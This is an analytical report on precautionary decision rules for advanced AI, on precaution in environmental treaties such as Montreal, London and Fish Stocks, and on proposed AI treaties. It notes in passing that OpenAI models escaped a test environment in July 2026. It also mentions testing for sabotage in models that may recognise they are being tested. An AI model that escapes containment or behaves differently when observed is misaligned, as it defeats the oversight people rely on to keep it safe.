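The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here means holding back. Because it compares only the worst outcomes, it can be absurdly cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

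Maxmin expected utility makes some use of the experts' estimates. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from an experiment with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People who can win $100 by drawing a given color prefer the first urn, whichever color they have to bet on. No single probability explains this, because anyone who thinks the second urn has fewer than 50 red balls should prefer that urn when betting on black. Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that people consider a range of possible mixtures and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. Someone who thinks the second urn holds between 30 and 70 red balls would value either bet on it at $30, compared with $50 for the first urn.

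This may be irrational in a laboratory, but *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) argues that it can be reasonable elsewhere. When two models of a danger give completely different answers, the truth may match neither, as if the urn also held green balls.

In the AI example, maxmin expected utility favors holding back, which is worth 20, because the lowest expected value of going ahead is −175. If the estimates ran only from 0.1 to 5 percent, going ahead would be worth at least 45, and the rule would favor that instead. The result depends on the highest probability the government takes seriously, so a single very pessimistic forecaster could determine it. Farber describes a milder rule that takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. Under that rule, the government should hold back if it gives the lowest value more than about 29 percent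 of the weight, though no evidence can show what the weight should be.

Minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested, compares each outcome with the best the government could have achieved in the same circumstances. The difference is the regret. If the government holds back and AI would have been safe, its regret is 80. If it goes ahead and AI is catastrophic, its regret is 1,020. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, so it also favors holding back.

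Someone with no information might instead treat both outcomes as equally likely, which makes going ahead worth −450. Sunstein argues in *We simply do not know* that this assumption is as arbitrary as any other. An analyst who split "AI proves safe" into fifteen good outcomes, and gave each the same probability as catastrophe, would put the risk of catastrophe at about 6 percent and recommend going ahead.

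### When others go ahead anyway

Now suppose that holding back does not prevent the catastrophe, because companies in another country build the same system. The bad outcome is then −1,000 in both rows of the table. Going ahead is never worse, and it is better by 80 if AI proves safe. Under maximin, the two options now tie. Under minimax regret and maxmin expected utility, the government should now go ahead, even though it fears the catastrophe as much as before.

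In practice, one country's restraint might work, for instance by persuading others to follow. At a 25 percent risk, holding back has the higher expected value only if it has at least a 24 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. At a 10 percent risk, that chance has to be at least 71 percent. A government therefore has as much reason to find out whether other countries would join it as to improve its estimate of the danger.

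The rules can also give different answers about a precaution that may not work. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that people might save by adding iron acetate, which would harm animals that drink from it. Some scientists think the treatment is necessary, others think the lake will recover by itself, and the rest think it will die regardless. Hansson scored the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. Under maximin, the better choice is to do nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, whereas the treatment could fail and leave a total of −17. Under minimax regret, the better choice is to treat the lake, because a wasted treatment is 5 points worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing when treatment would have worked is 7 points worse than treating.

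For AI, minimax regret similarly favors restraint as long as restraint might work, since the government risks losing 80 to avoid losing 1,020. But the rule does not depend on how likely restraint is to work, so it would still favor restraint if the chance of success were one in a million, which is hard to defend.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under special conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice. In one of his examples, a person chooses between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be foolish to take the first.

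The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions for Gardiner's core precautionary principle. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, also includes the condition that the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe. Holding back AI meets some of them better than others:

| Condition | Does holding back AI meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Probabilities are unknown or very insecure | Largely, since experts disagree widely |
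| People care little about gains beyond what the precaution guarantees | Doubtful, since AI might bring longer lives and great wealth |
| The alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes | Yes, if extinction is possible |
| The threat is realistic | Disputed |
| The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe | Only if everyone else holds back too |

Sunstein objects in *We simply do not know* that Gardiner's conditions for following maximin make the principle trivial. People would pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe without needing the principle. But real precautions are expensive, and eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also sacrifice enormous gains in health and safety. Gardiner thought climate change met his conditions because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein replies that actually following maximin would require far higher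 spending, which would increase poverty and unemployment.

Steel adds that rules that usually conflict with maximin agree with it when Gardiner's conditions hold, so these easy cases show little about what to do in harder ones. The AI example supports this, since all three rules favored holding back when holding back was sure to work but diverged once it might fail.

Sunstein (2005) nevertheless defended a version of precaution in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, proposing an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" under which regulators who face a catastrophic risk of unknown probability may do best to follow maximin. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also defended it on political grounds, arguing that officials tend to delay when the costs of a precaution come now and the benefits come much later.

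Farber explains that Sunstein offered weaker and stronger versions of this principle. The weakest only requires regulators to consider unlikely catastrophes. A stronger one adds a margin of safety, like an insurance policy, whose size depends on its cost. Under the strongest, regulators try to eliminate the worst case entirely. The insurance version suits AI best because it lets a government adopt inexpensive protections without committing to give up all of AI's benefits.

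People may want this insurance even when they know the odds. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) distinguishes caution about unknown probabilities from a general willingness to give bad outcomes extra weight. If scientists proved that the risk in the AI example was 5 percent, going ahead would have an expected value of 45. Someone who was cautious only because the odds were unknown should then accept the gamble, but someone who gives extra weight to ruin could still refuse. Buchak argues that this second attitude is the better foundation for precaution. If she is right, there could still be reason for precaution after estimates improve.

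### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues against a stronger version of the principle, which requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein objects that regulation and inaction both create risks, so this version forbids every option and gives no guidance.

The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar argument about catastrophes. Burning fossil fuels might conceivably end humanity, but so might giving them up, if that caused an economic collapse and then a nuclear war. Likewise, AI might kill everyone, but a ban on AI might leave humanity without a defense against an engineered plague.

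Defenders of precaution reply that action and inaction are rarely equally dangerous. Steel examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation, or only a mild one, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Slow responses to early warnings had frequently led to serious harm. This record supports more precaution against pollutants and unsafe products, but is weaker evidence about AI, because halting AI development would be far more expensive than adding a label.

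Another reply is that only plausible dangers should count. The philosopher David Resnik requires scientific arguments for a threat, such as a precedent or a close analogy, but not a probability. By that standard, the fear that AI systems will escape human control has some support, since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. There is much less support for the speculation that AI might cool the planet to keep its computers running well. But escaping a test environment is a much smaller event than causing human extinction, so experts who agree about the precedent can still disagree about whether the larger danger is realistic.

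Steel points out that a minimum standard of evidence does not remove the contradiction, because the side effects of a precaution may meet the same standard. His solution is to require proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions. In practice, a government would first choose a safety target and then demand as little evidence of a threat as it could without making the principle contradictory.

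Suppose the precautionary principle is used to avoid human extinction. If a bare possibility of extinction is enough to trigger it, the principle forbids both building superintelligent AI and banning it, since either could conceivably lead to extinction. If the principle instead requires a credible scientific argument, it can support a ban, as long as nobody has such an argument that the ban itself would lead to extinction. The same version might reject enforcing the ban by bombing data centers in a country with nuclear weapons.

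Steel's procedure is an improvement, but its result depends on the target the government sets. If the target is to avoid any decision that could lead to tens of millions of deaths, a ban that delays medical advances could also count as a threat. The procedure keeps the principle coherent, but the government still has to decide which harms matter most.

### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that some risks are unacceptable however small they look, because the loss would be permanent, as when a gambler loses everything or a species goes extinct. Repeating a small risk of ruin makes ruin increasingly likely. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 each time, the total chance of ruin is about 10 percent after 1,000 attempts, 63 percent after 10,000, and over 99 percent after 50,000. Each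 attempt looks reasonable by itself, but a policy of accepting them leads to almost certain ruin. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as inevitable, and that whoever proposes an activity with such a risk should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

They apply this only to harm that is irreversible and can spread through an entire system. That excludes crossing the road, since one pedestrian's death does not cause anyone else's. It also excludes small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would do mostly local damage. They include genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and interbreed with wild ones. AI arguably fits their description better than crops do, since people can copy a model around the world in hours and many institutions may depend on the same one.

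The mathematics is correct, but ruin becomes certain only if the risk of each attempt doesn't shrink fast enough. If the first attempt carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 1 in 5,000 however many attempts follow. The argument is therefore strong against releasing an endless series of slightly dangerous AI models, but weaker against building one system that would make further risks unnecessary. However, nobody knows how to confirm in advance that a system would do that.

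Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so that no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This raises Manson's problem again. If banning AI and building it both carry some chance of extinction, the expected harm of each is infinite, and comparing the two cannot show which is better.

Their best reply is that governments should prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new intervention, because interventions have unforeseen side effects. Nature has a long record of not destroying all life, which a new technology lacks. By the 3/n rule, about 300,000 years of human survival suggest a natural extinction risk below about 1 in 100,000 per year, although only survivors can make that calculation. But the record does not cover nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so a world without advanced AI has not been tested well enough to support the argument. Comparing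 that world's dangers with those of AI also requires estimating probabilities again.

One part of their advice, to use barriers that keep a local failure from spreading, applies even if the possible harm is finite. For AI, this could mean making sure that hospitals and power grids do not all rely on the same model.

### Policies that work across many models

In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American research organization RAND presented a more practical approach, now known as robust decision making. Analysts look for a policy that does tolerably well across many models of the future, even if it is not the best in any of them. They start with a proposed policy and run it through computer models hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions. They identify the conditions under which it fails, then revise it or add a plan for changing course if those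 conditions start to appear.

A government could use this approach to consider a third option for AI, which is to allow development in stages and stop at the first serious sign of danger. Suppose every developer has to follow the policy, and the outcomes are as follows:

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is dangerous, with warning signs | AI is dangerous, without warning signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
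| Go ahead | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Go ahead in stages | 80 | 10 | −1,000 |
| Hold back | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The staged policy is within 20 points of the best result in the first two columns, but it fails completely in the third. If the chance of a catastrophe with warning signs is 4 percent, the staged policy has a higher expected value than holding back, but only if the chance of a catastrophe without warning signs is below about 5 percent. The question becomes whether a dangerous system would reveal itself, rather than how large the total risk is. Researchers can study that with planted sabotage, if the model doesn't recognize the test.

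Delay can also be robust, because a government can reverse it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a reversible choice has extra value when people expect to learn more later. In the original two-outcome example, suppose that waiting a year lowers the payoff by 10 and reveals for certain whether the system is safe. The government then gets 90 if it is safe and 10 if it is not. Waiting is better than going ahead at once if the risk is above about 1 percent, compared with the 7.3 percent needed to justify holding back permanently. If the year reveals nothing, the government has lost 10. The delay is also irreversible for people who die during the year and whom AI would have saved.

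Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA would qualify, because it also obstructs criminals who don't use AI. Requiring companies to report dangerous incidents probably would too. But robust decision making also tests a policy against the models in which the risk is high, and DNA screening by itself would not stop an AI system that had escaped human control.

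Governments can adopt policies that require little sacrifice without settling the argument about probabilities. A long halt to the most advanced AI development is different because it would be a serious mistake if the risk is negligible and might save everyone if the risk is high, and no redesign would give it a good result in both cases. If more research is unlikely to reveal which case is true, and a dangerous system might give no warning, governments have to choose between accepting a possible catastrophe and giving up large benefits that may have been safe to take.

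## What has precaution required of states in environmental treaties?

Governments have faced this kind of choice before, over gases that might destroy the ozone layer, fish stocks that nobody could count and crops that might spread. Since the 1980s they have written precaution into dozens of environmental treaties, and judges have had to decide what it requires of states. Precaution requires rather little by itself, and the treaties that changed behavior most added more specific terms, such as a list, a number or a deadline.

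### What Principle 15 rules out

The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

The precautionary approach stops states from using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, but it leaves them other reasons. Suppose fish are dying downstream of a paint factory, and biologists suspect a solvent but can't prove it. The government may not wait merely because proof is missing. It may still do nothing on the grounds that the river will recover, that a filter costs too much, or that it has no inspectors, since states need to apply the approach only "according to their capabilities".

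The term "cost-effective" is also ambiguous. To an economist, a cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given goal, which can be found without estimating a probability. Officials often take the term to mean that a measure must be worth its cost, and judging that again requires an estimate of the risk. Principle 15 doesn't specify how much evidence makes a threat credible, who has to supply it, or when a precaution should end. The declaration is not binding, although many later treaties copied its language.

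Lawyers call Principle 15 a weak version of precaution because it only bars states from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982 with only the United States voting against, was closer to the strong version that Sunstein criticized. Under the Charter, an activity should not proceed if people do not fully understand its potential harm.

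### A list of what countries may dump

A 1972 international convention prohibited the dumping at sea of substances on a blacklist, and governments could license the dumping of almost anything else. The London Protocol of 1996, which took effect ten years later, reversed the rule. Its text, in the IEA Database Project's *London Dumping Protocol* (1996), obliges members to prohibit all dumping except for seven kinds of waste. The original seven were dredged material, sewage sludge, fish waste, old ships and platforms, inert rock and soil, natural organic matter, and bulky items such as scrap steel from places like small islands that have no other way to dispose of them. A newly invented chemical, which the 1972 rule allowed to be dumped until governments agreed that it was harmful, is now illegal to dump until they agree to allow it.

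Listed waste still needs a permit. The authority must refuse one if the applicant could reuse, recycle or treat the waste without undue risk or disproportionate cost. It also checks the waste against national limits for substances such as mercury and cadmium. Waste above an upper limit can't be dumped unless treatment makes it acceptable. Waste below a lower limit causes little concern, and anything in between needs closer study. The authority must also refuse a permit if the applicant can't describe the waste well enough for anyone to assess its effects. The protocol therefore uses risk assessment only to decide which exceptions to allow.

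The protocol also contains a general duty to take preventive measures when there is "reason to believe" that waste is likely to cause harm, even without conclusive evidence. When joining, a country can declare that it must consent before any dispute over that duty goes to arbitration. It cannot do this for the ban, so governments were evidently more willing to accept binding arbitration over a specific list than over a general principle.

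### Fishing limits that tighten when data are poor

The Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 covers fish, such as tuna, that move between national waters and the high seas. The Centre for International Law's text of the *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement* requires states to be more cautious when their information is uncertain or inadequate. They do this by setting a target reference point for each stock, which managers aim to meet on average, and a limit reference point, which they should have only a very low risk of crossing. Governments must also agree in advance what they will do if the stock gets close to the limit, so that a survey that finds too few fish leads to a smaller catch instead of a new negotiation.

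The agreement's minimum standard for the limit is the fishing rate that produces the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can support indefinitely. This was a change for the many fisheries bodies that had treated that rate as their goal. According to an older account by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the Atlantic tuna commission had not yet set any limits, partly because its own target was the same as the agreement's limit.

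Scientists then add a margin for error. One method, which the tuna commission ICCAT describes, comes from a study group of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea. In its usual form it is

precautionary fishing rate = limit rate × e^(−2s)

where s measures the error in the estimated fishing rate. With an s of 0.2, boats may fish at 67 percent of the limit rate. With an s of 0.35, they may fish at only 50 percent. Poor data therefore cost the fishing industry part of its catch, which gives it a reason to help improve them.

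When data are scarce, managers must set provisional numbers by analogy with similar, better-known stocks and monitor the fishery more closely. New fisheries start with cautious catch limits, which stay in force until scientists can assess the effects of fishing.

Precaution of this kind can be criticized for false precision. The FAO has warned managers not to rely on "pseudo-quantitative reference points of dubious precision", and another FAO paper acknowledges that the values are often arbitrary. NAMMCO (2021), the North Atlantic commission for marine mammals, notes that managers can instead use a direct measurement, such as the catch per unit of fishing effort. A rough number can still be a useful trigger if everyone has agreed beforehand to act on it.

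### The right to refuse an import

The Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2003, covers living genetically modified organisms. Before shipping modified seeds for planting, an exporter must notify the importing country, which normally has 270 days to decide. Under Article 10, the country's silence does not count as consent (Convention on Biological Diversity, *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*). The country may refuse the seeds even if scientific knowledge is too limited to establish how much harm they could do, but it must give reasons. The procedure also requires a scientific risk assessment, according to the law firm Schiff Hardin (2021).

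The Cartagena Protocol allows but does not require countries to take precautions, so one country can approve genetically modified seeds on the same evidence that led another to refuse them. Grain for food or animal feed goes through a lighter procedure, so the full procedure does not cover most of the trade in modified crops.

### Early cuts and scheduled tightening

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, after British scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but before researchers had confirmed that CFCs caused it.

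The Montreal Protocol mentions precautionary measures in its preamble, but it bound states through a timetable of cuts. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by a fifth and later by half. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. Members can then speed up the cuts for everyone without a new treaty, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and poor countries. Governments used this procedure in 1990 to replace the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had longer to comply and received money to convert their factories. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined.

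The members of the biodiversity convention took a much looser approach in 2010 to geoengineering, large-scale interventions to counter climate change such as fertilizing the ocean with iron. They asked governments to prevent any such activity that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, except for small, controlled studies. The decision isn't binding and provides for no inspections, and the United States never joined the convention. Two years later, a private project dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulfate into the Pacific off Canada. Large experiments have remained rare, though local opposition and a lack of money may explain that just as well as the decision does.

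### What judges have made of it

A treaty binds only the countries that join it, but a rule that states follow in practice and regard as law becomes customary law, which binds nearly every state. Lawyers have therefore argued for decades about whether precaution has become customary law.

In the 1990s, the European Communities claimed that precaution had become part of general international law. They were defending a ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which the United States and Canada had challenged at the World Trade Organization. The United States called precaution an "approach" rather than a principle, and Canada called it an emerging principle of law. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found its status in general international law "less than clear" and declined to settle it. The Appellate Body held that precaution did not, in any case, override the explicit duty to base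 food restrictions on a risk assessment. The European Communities lost because their studies had not looked specifically at hormone residues in meat.

The ruling allowed more caution than the result suggests. The European Commission emphasized that governments may act in good faith on a minority view if it comes from "qualified and respected scientists". Europe kept its ban, accepted retaliatory American and Canadian tariffs for years, and then settled by admitting more hormone-free beef.

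The same three parties, joined by Argentina, went back to the WTO over genetically modified crops, because Europe had stopped approving them. According to a WTO summary (2006), the panel found that an undeclared moratorium between 1999 and 2003 had caused "undue delays", and that Europe had taken too long over 24 of 27 individual applications. The panel also ruled against bans by several European countries because no adequate risk assessment supported them, but it rejected most of the other complaints. The campaign group GMWatch reported in *WTO GM ruling threatens precautionary approach* (2006) that Europe could not use the Cartagena Protocol in its defence, because the United States had not joined it. However, the panel did not require Europe to approve any crop, and the Oakland Institute noted that countries could still ban individual products if they assessed the risk properly.

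Tribunals for the sea have asked more of states. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand tried to stop Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) could not resolve the scientific dispute, but it ordered urgent limits on the catch anyway. (An arbitration panel revoked the order a year later for lack of jurisdiction.)

The tribunal had a second opportunity to rule on precaution after Nauru and Tonga sponsored companies to explore the seabed for minerals. Nauru wanted to know what a sponsoring country would be responsible for. In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), eleven judges held unanimously that the mining regulations had turned Principle 15 into a binding obligation. They also held that precaution is part of due diligence, the general duty to take appropriate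 care. A state fails in that duty by ignoring "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the scientific evidence is insufficient. The judges saw a "trend" toward making precaution customary law, which implies that it was not yet fully customary law.

The International Court of Justice adopted the same reasoning in its 2025 opinion on climate change. All states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and precaution helps determine how much care that duty requires. But the court treated precaution as a guiding principle, not as a separate obligation under the climate treaties. It also called the risk to the climate "indisputably established", so its strict standard of care didn't depend much on precaution. Elsewhere in the opinion, the court expects "prudence and caution" with technologies that carry risks of their own. In *Science and the Precautionary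 Principle*, the legal scholar Caroline Foster suggests that this could cover reflecting sunlight to cool the planet.

The trade rulings and the maritime ones conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different situations. A government has to produce a risk assessment if it blocks other people's goods, but when it sponsors a risky activity, it can't use the lack of one as a reason to ignore the danger.

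### Where precaution changed behavior

| Rule | Alternatives | Who had to change | Trigger for action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol | substitutes within a few years | a small number of chemical companies | dated cuts | about 99 percent of the controlled substances gone |
| London Protocol | recycling or disposal on land | holders of dumping permits | reverse list | industrial dumping largely ended among members |
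| Fish Stocks Agreement | few, apart from fishing less | thousands of boats from many countries | reference points | good for most major tunas, poor for many other stocks |
| Climate convention of 1992 | expensive until recently | almost everyone | none in its precaution clause | carbon dioxide emissions up by more than 60 percent |

The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040. This is the best result any environmental treaty has had, but precaution explains only part of it. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, expected to sell the replacements. The American government's cost-benefit analysis also favored deep cuts. By the time governments agreed to a complete phase-out, scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone hole, so only the first cuts were precautionary. Those cuts still mattered because they started the search for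 substitutes and created the procedure for making deeper ones.

Monitoring kept the Montreal Protocol working. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Scientists used measurements from stations in Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell quickly after the authorities there acted. A country's own reports would probably not have revealed the increase.

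The London Protocol is a weaker case than it appears in the table. Members of the older convention had voted before 1996 to end the dumping of industrial and radioactive waste, so the reverse list mainly made those decisions harder to undo. Fewer than 60 countries have joined the protocol, and the United States is not among them.

Without a binding trigger, a fisheries body can set quotas above what its scientists advise, as ICCAT did for Atlantic bluefin tuna. In 2008 its scientists recommended a catch of at most 15,000 tonnes for the eastern stock, and its members set a quota of 22,000. They cut it to 13,500 the next year, when other governments were proposing to ban international trade in the fish. The stock recovered, and in 2022 ICCAT adopted a formula that sets quotas automatically from measures of abundance. A 2025 global review found that 87 percent of the main tuna stocks were at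 sustainable levels, but about 35 percent of all fish stocks were overfished. Many of the overfished stocks are in national waters, where the 1995 agreement has less influence.

The climate convention repeats Principle 15 almost word for word. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitute for most of the period, nearly every business and household burned them, and the clause did not specify how much anyone had to cut. Four cases can't separate these causes, since the treaties with clear triggers also tended to address easier problems. The tuna quotas are the best evidence that triggers matter in themselves, because the fish, the boats and the buyers stayed much the same while the rules changed.

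### Protectionism and lost benefits

Precaution is a convenient argument for a government that wants to protect its farmers. Principle 12 of the Rio Declaration warns against environmental measures that serve as a "disguised restriction on international trade". European cattle farmers benefited from the hormone ban, though they couldn't use the hormones either. According to the Jean Monnet Program (2006), the appeals judges rejected a finding that Europe had acted from protectionist motives.

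Motives are hard to prove, so procedural rules are a better safeguard. A country that has to publish its reasons, assess the risk and decide by a deadline can still be cautious, but it will find it harder to disguise protectionism as caution. The Cartagena Protocol includes versions of all three requirements, though its deadline is weak because an importing country can in effect refuse by never answering.

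The biotechnology industry's trade group argued in Times Higher Education's *EuropaBio Q&A on the WTO trade dispute over genetically modified products* that precaution can delay a product "for years or even decades" by demanding proof of safety. The usual example is golden rice, which scientists modified around 2000 to prevent vitamin A deficiency. The Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024, citing the lack of scientific certainty about its safety. Some of the earlier delay was technical, because the first versions contained too little of the vitamin's precursor and some later ones yielded poorly. The court's decision is harder to defend, because regulators in several countries had by then judged the rice safe to eat.

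CISDL, a legal research center in Montreal, replies that developing countries often have less access to scientific analysis and may therefore need precaution more. That is a good reason to let them wait for information, but they should still consider what other countries have already gathered. WTO rules let a country restrict a food temporarily when the evidence is insufficient, but the country must look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Europe chose not to rely on that provision in the hormones case because it wanted a permanent ban.

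### The dispute over the deep seabed

Governments are now arguing about how much precaution to apply to deep-sea mining before the industry exists. Companies want to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor, four kilometers down. By late 2025, about 40 countries supported a ban or a pause until scientists know more. The nodules take millions of years to grow, biologists have not yet named most of the species that live among them, and the tracks of a 1979 mining test were still visible more than 40 years later. Supporters of mining answer that the nodules contain nickel and cobalt for batteries, and that mining those metals on land destroys rainforest.

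The High Seas Treaty, which took effect on January 17, 2026, leaves the question open. It lists "the precautionary principle or precautionary approach, as appropriate" among its principles, wording that preserves the old transatlantic disagreement. It also provides for marine reserves and environmental assessments on the high seas, but its members must not undermine existing organizations, including the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining. The London Protocol doesn't settle the question either, because it excludes waste from seabed mining.

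In 2011, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found a binding duty of precaution in the International Seabed Authority's regulations on exploration. The judges expected the Authority to repeat or strengthen that duty in its rules for commercial mining, which it has spent years negotiating. Nauru tried to hurry the negotiations in 2021 by invoking a clause that set a two-year deadline, but the deadline passed without an agreement.

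In some ways a pause should be easier to achieve than most precautions, because few companies are ready to mine and many electric cars already use batteries without nickel or cobalt. But governments have not agreed on how much damage to the seabed is too much, and the United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, which created the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under a 1980 American law, and a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied within days. A pause by the Authority would not bind the United States, so it matters whether precaution is also required by customary law. If precaution is part of every state's customary duty to prevent harm, as the International Court of Justice held, the United States has that duty too, though probably no court could enforce it.

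## Could an agreement on AI use the same precautionary rules?

No treaty limits how capable AI systems may become, but researchers and campaigners have proposed rules for one, some of which resemble the environmental rules that changed behavior. An AI treaty could follow the London Protocol and prohibit any system above a certain size unless an authority approves it. It could also set a warning level below the level at which work must stop, as the fisheries bodies do, or require developers to show that a system is safe before they use it.

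### What campaigners and governments have asked for

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted "an uphill battle". A year later, in CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), supporters of the call were still asking governments to open negotiations, so the deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

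The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. According to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories would keep the ban until most scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. This is much stricter than Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, because uncertainty would be enough to keep the ban in place, while Principle 15 only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse to delay protective measures.

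The statement doesn't provide a test for either condition, or name anyone who could declare that a consensus on safety had been reached. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12 percent or more, so that consensus is a long way off. Public opinion is easier to measure. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that in the organizers' own polling, 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo.

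Governments have asked for less than precautionary rules. On September 21, 2026, 22 leaders and ministers, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want mandatory testing before deployment and ask UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The appeal doesn't mention precaution, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. Two weeks earlier, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

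Under the leaders' proposal, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting. The Fish Stocks Agreement was meant to avoid this by having governments settle their response before a bad survey arrives. The US government has meanwhile preferred a voluntary approach. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes an October agreement between the White House and several leading companies as a path toward self-regulation.

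### A reverse list for training runs

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. They would rather limit what the model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

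| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 10^22 | no approval needed | up to a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and the developer may use only listed techniques | up to two years on the same chips |
| More than 10^24 | prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used three times as many |

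The draft would prohibit training starting at a tenth of the amount of computation at which the European Union's AI Act only adds duties. Companies could keep using the models they already have. A developer would have to show inspectors its training code and data before starting a training run in the middle band. Anyone who broke the limits without authorization would count as trying to build superintelligence, so other countries would not have to prove intent. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a similar moratorium, based partly on treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

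Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving safety problems and agree on methods that work. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. This could take decades, and the United States and China would both have to consent, since each has a veto.

The veto also makes the limits hard to tighten. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for everyone.

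A limit on computation also loosens by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. At that rate, the time until a run of 10^22 operations could match one of 10^24 today is

ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

Someone with sixteen chips could then train, in a week and without anyone's approval, a model as capable as those the treaty was meant to prohibit. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. The Montreal Protocol never had to stop chemists from studying CFCs. Inspectors will find it much harder to check what thousands of researchers are working on than what a factory produces.

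### A warning level and a stopping level

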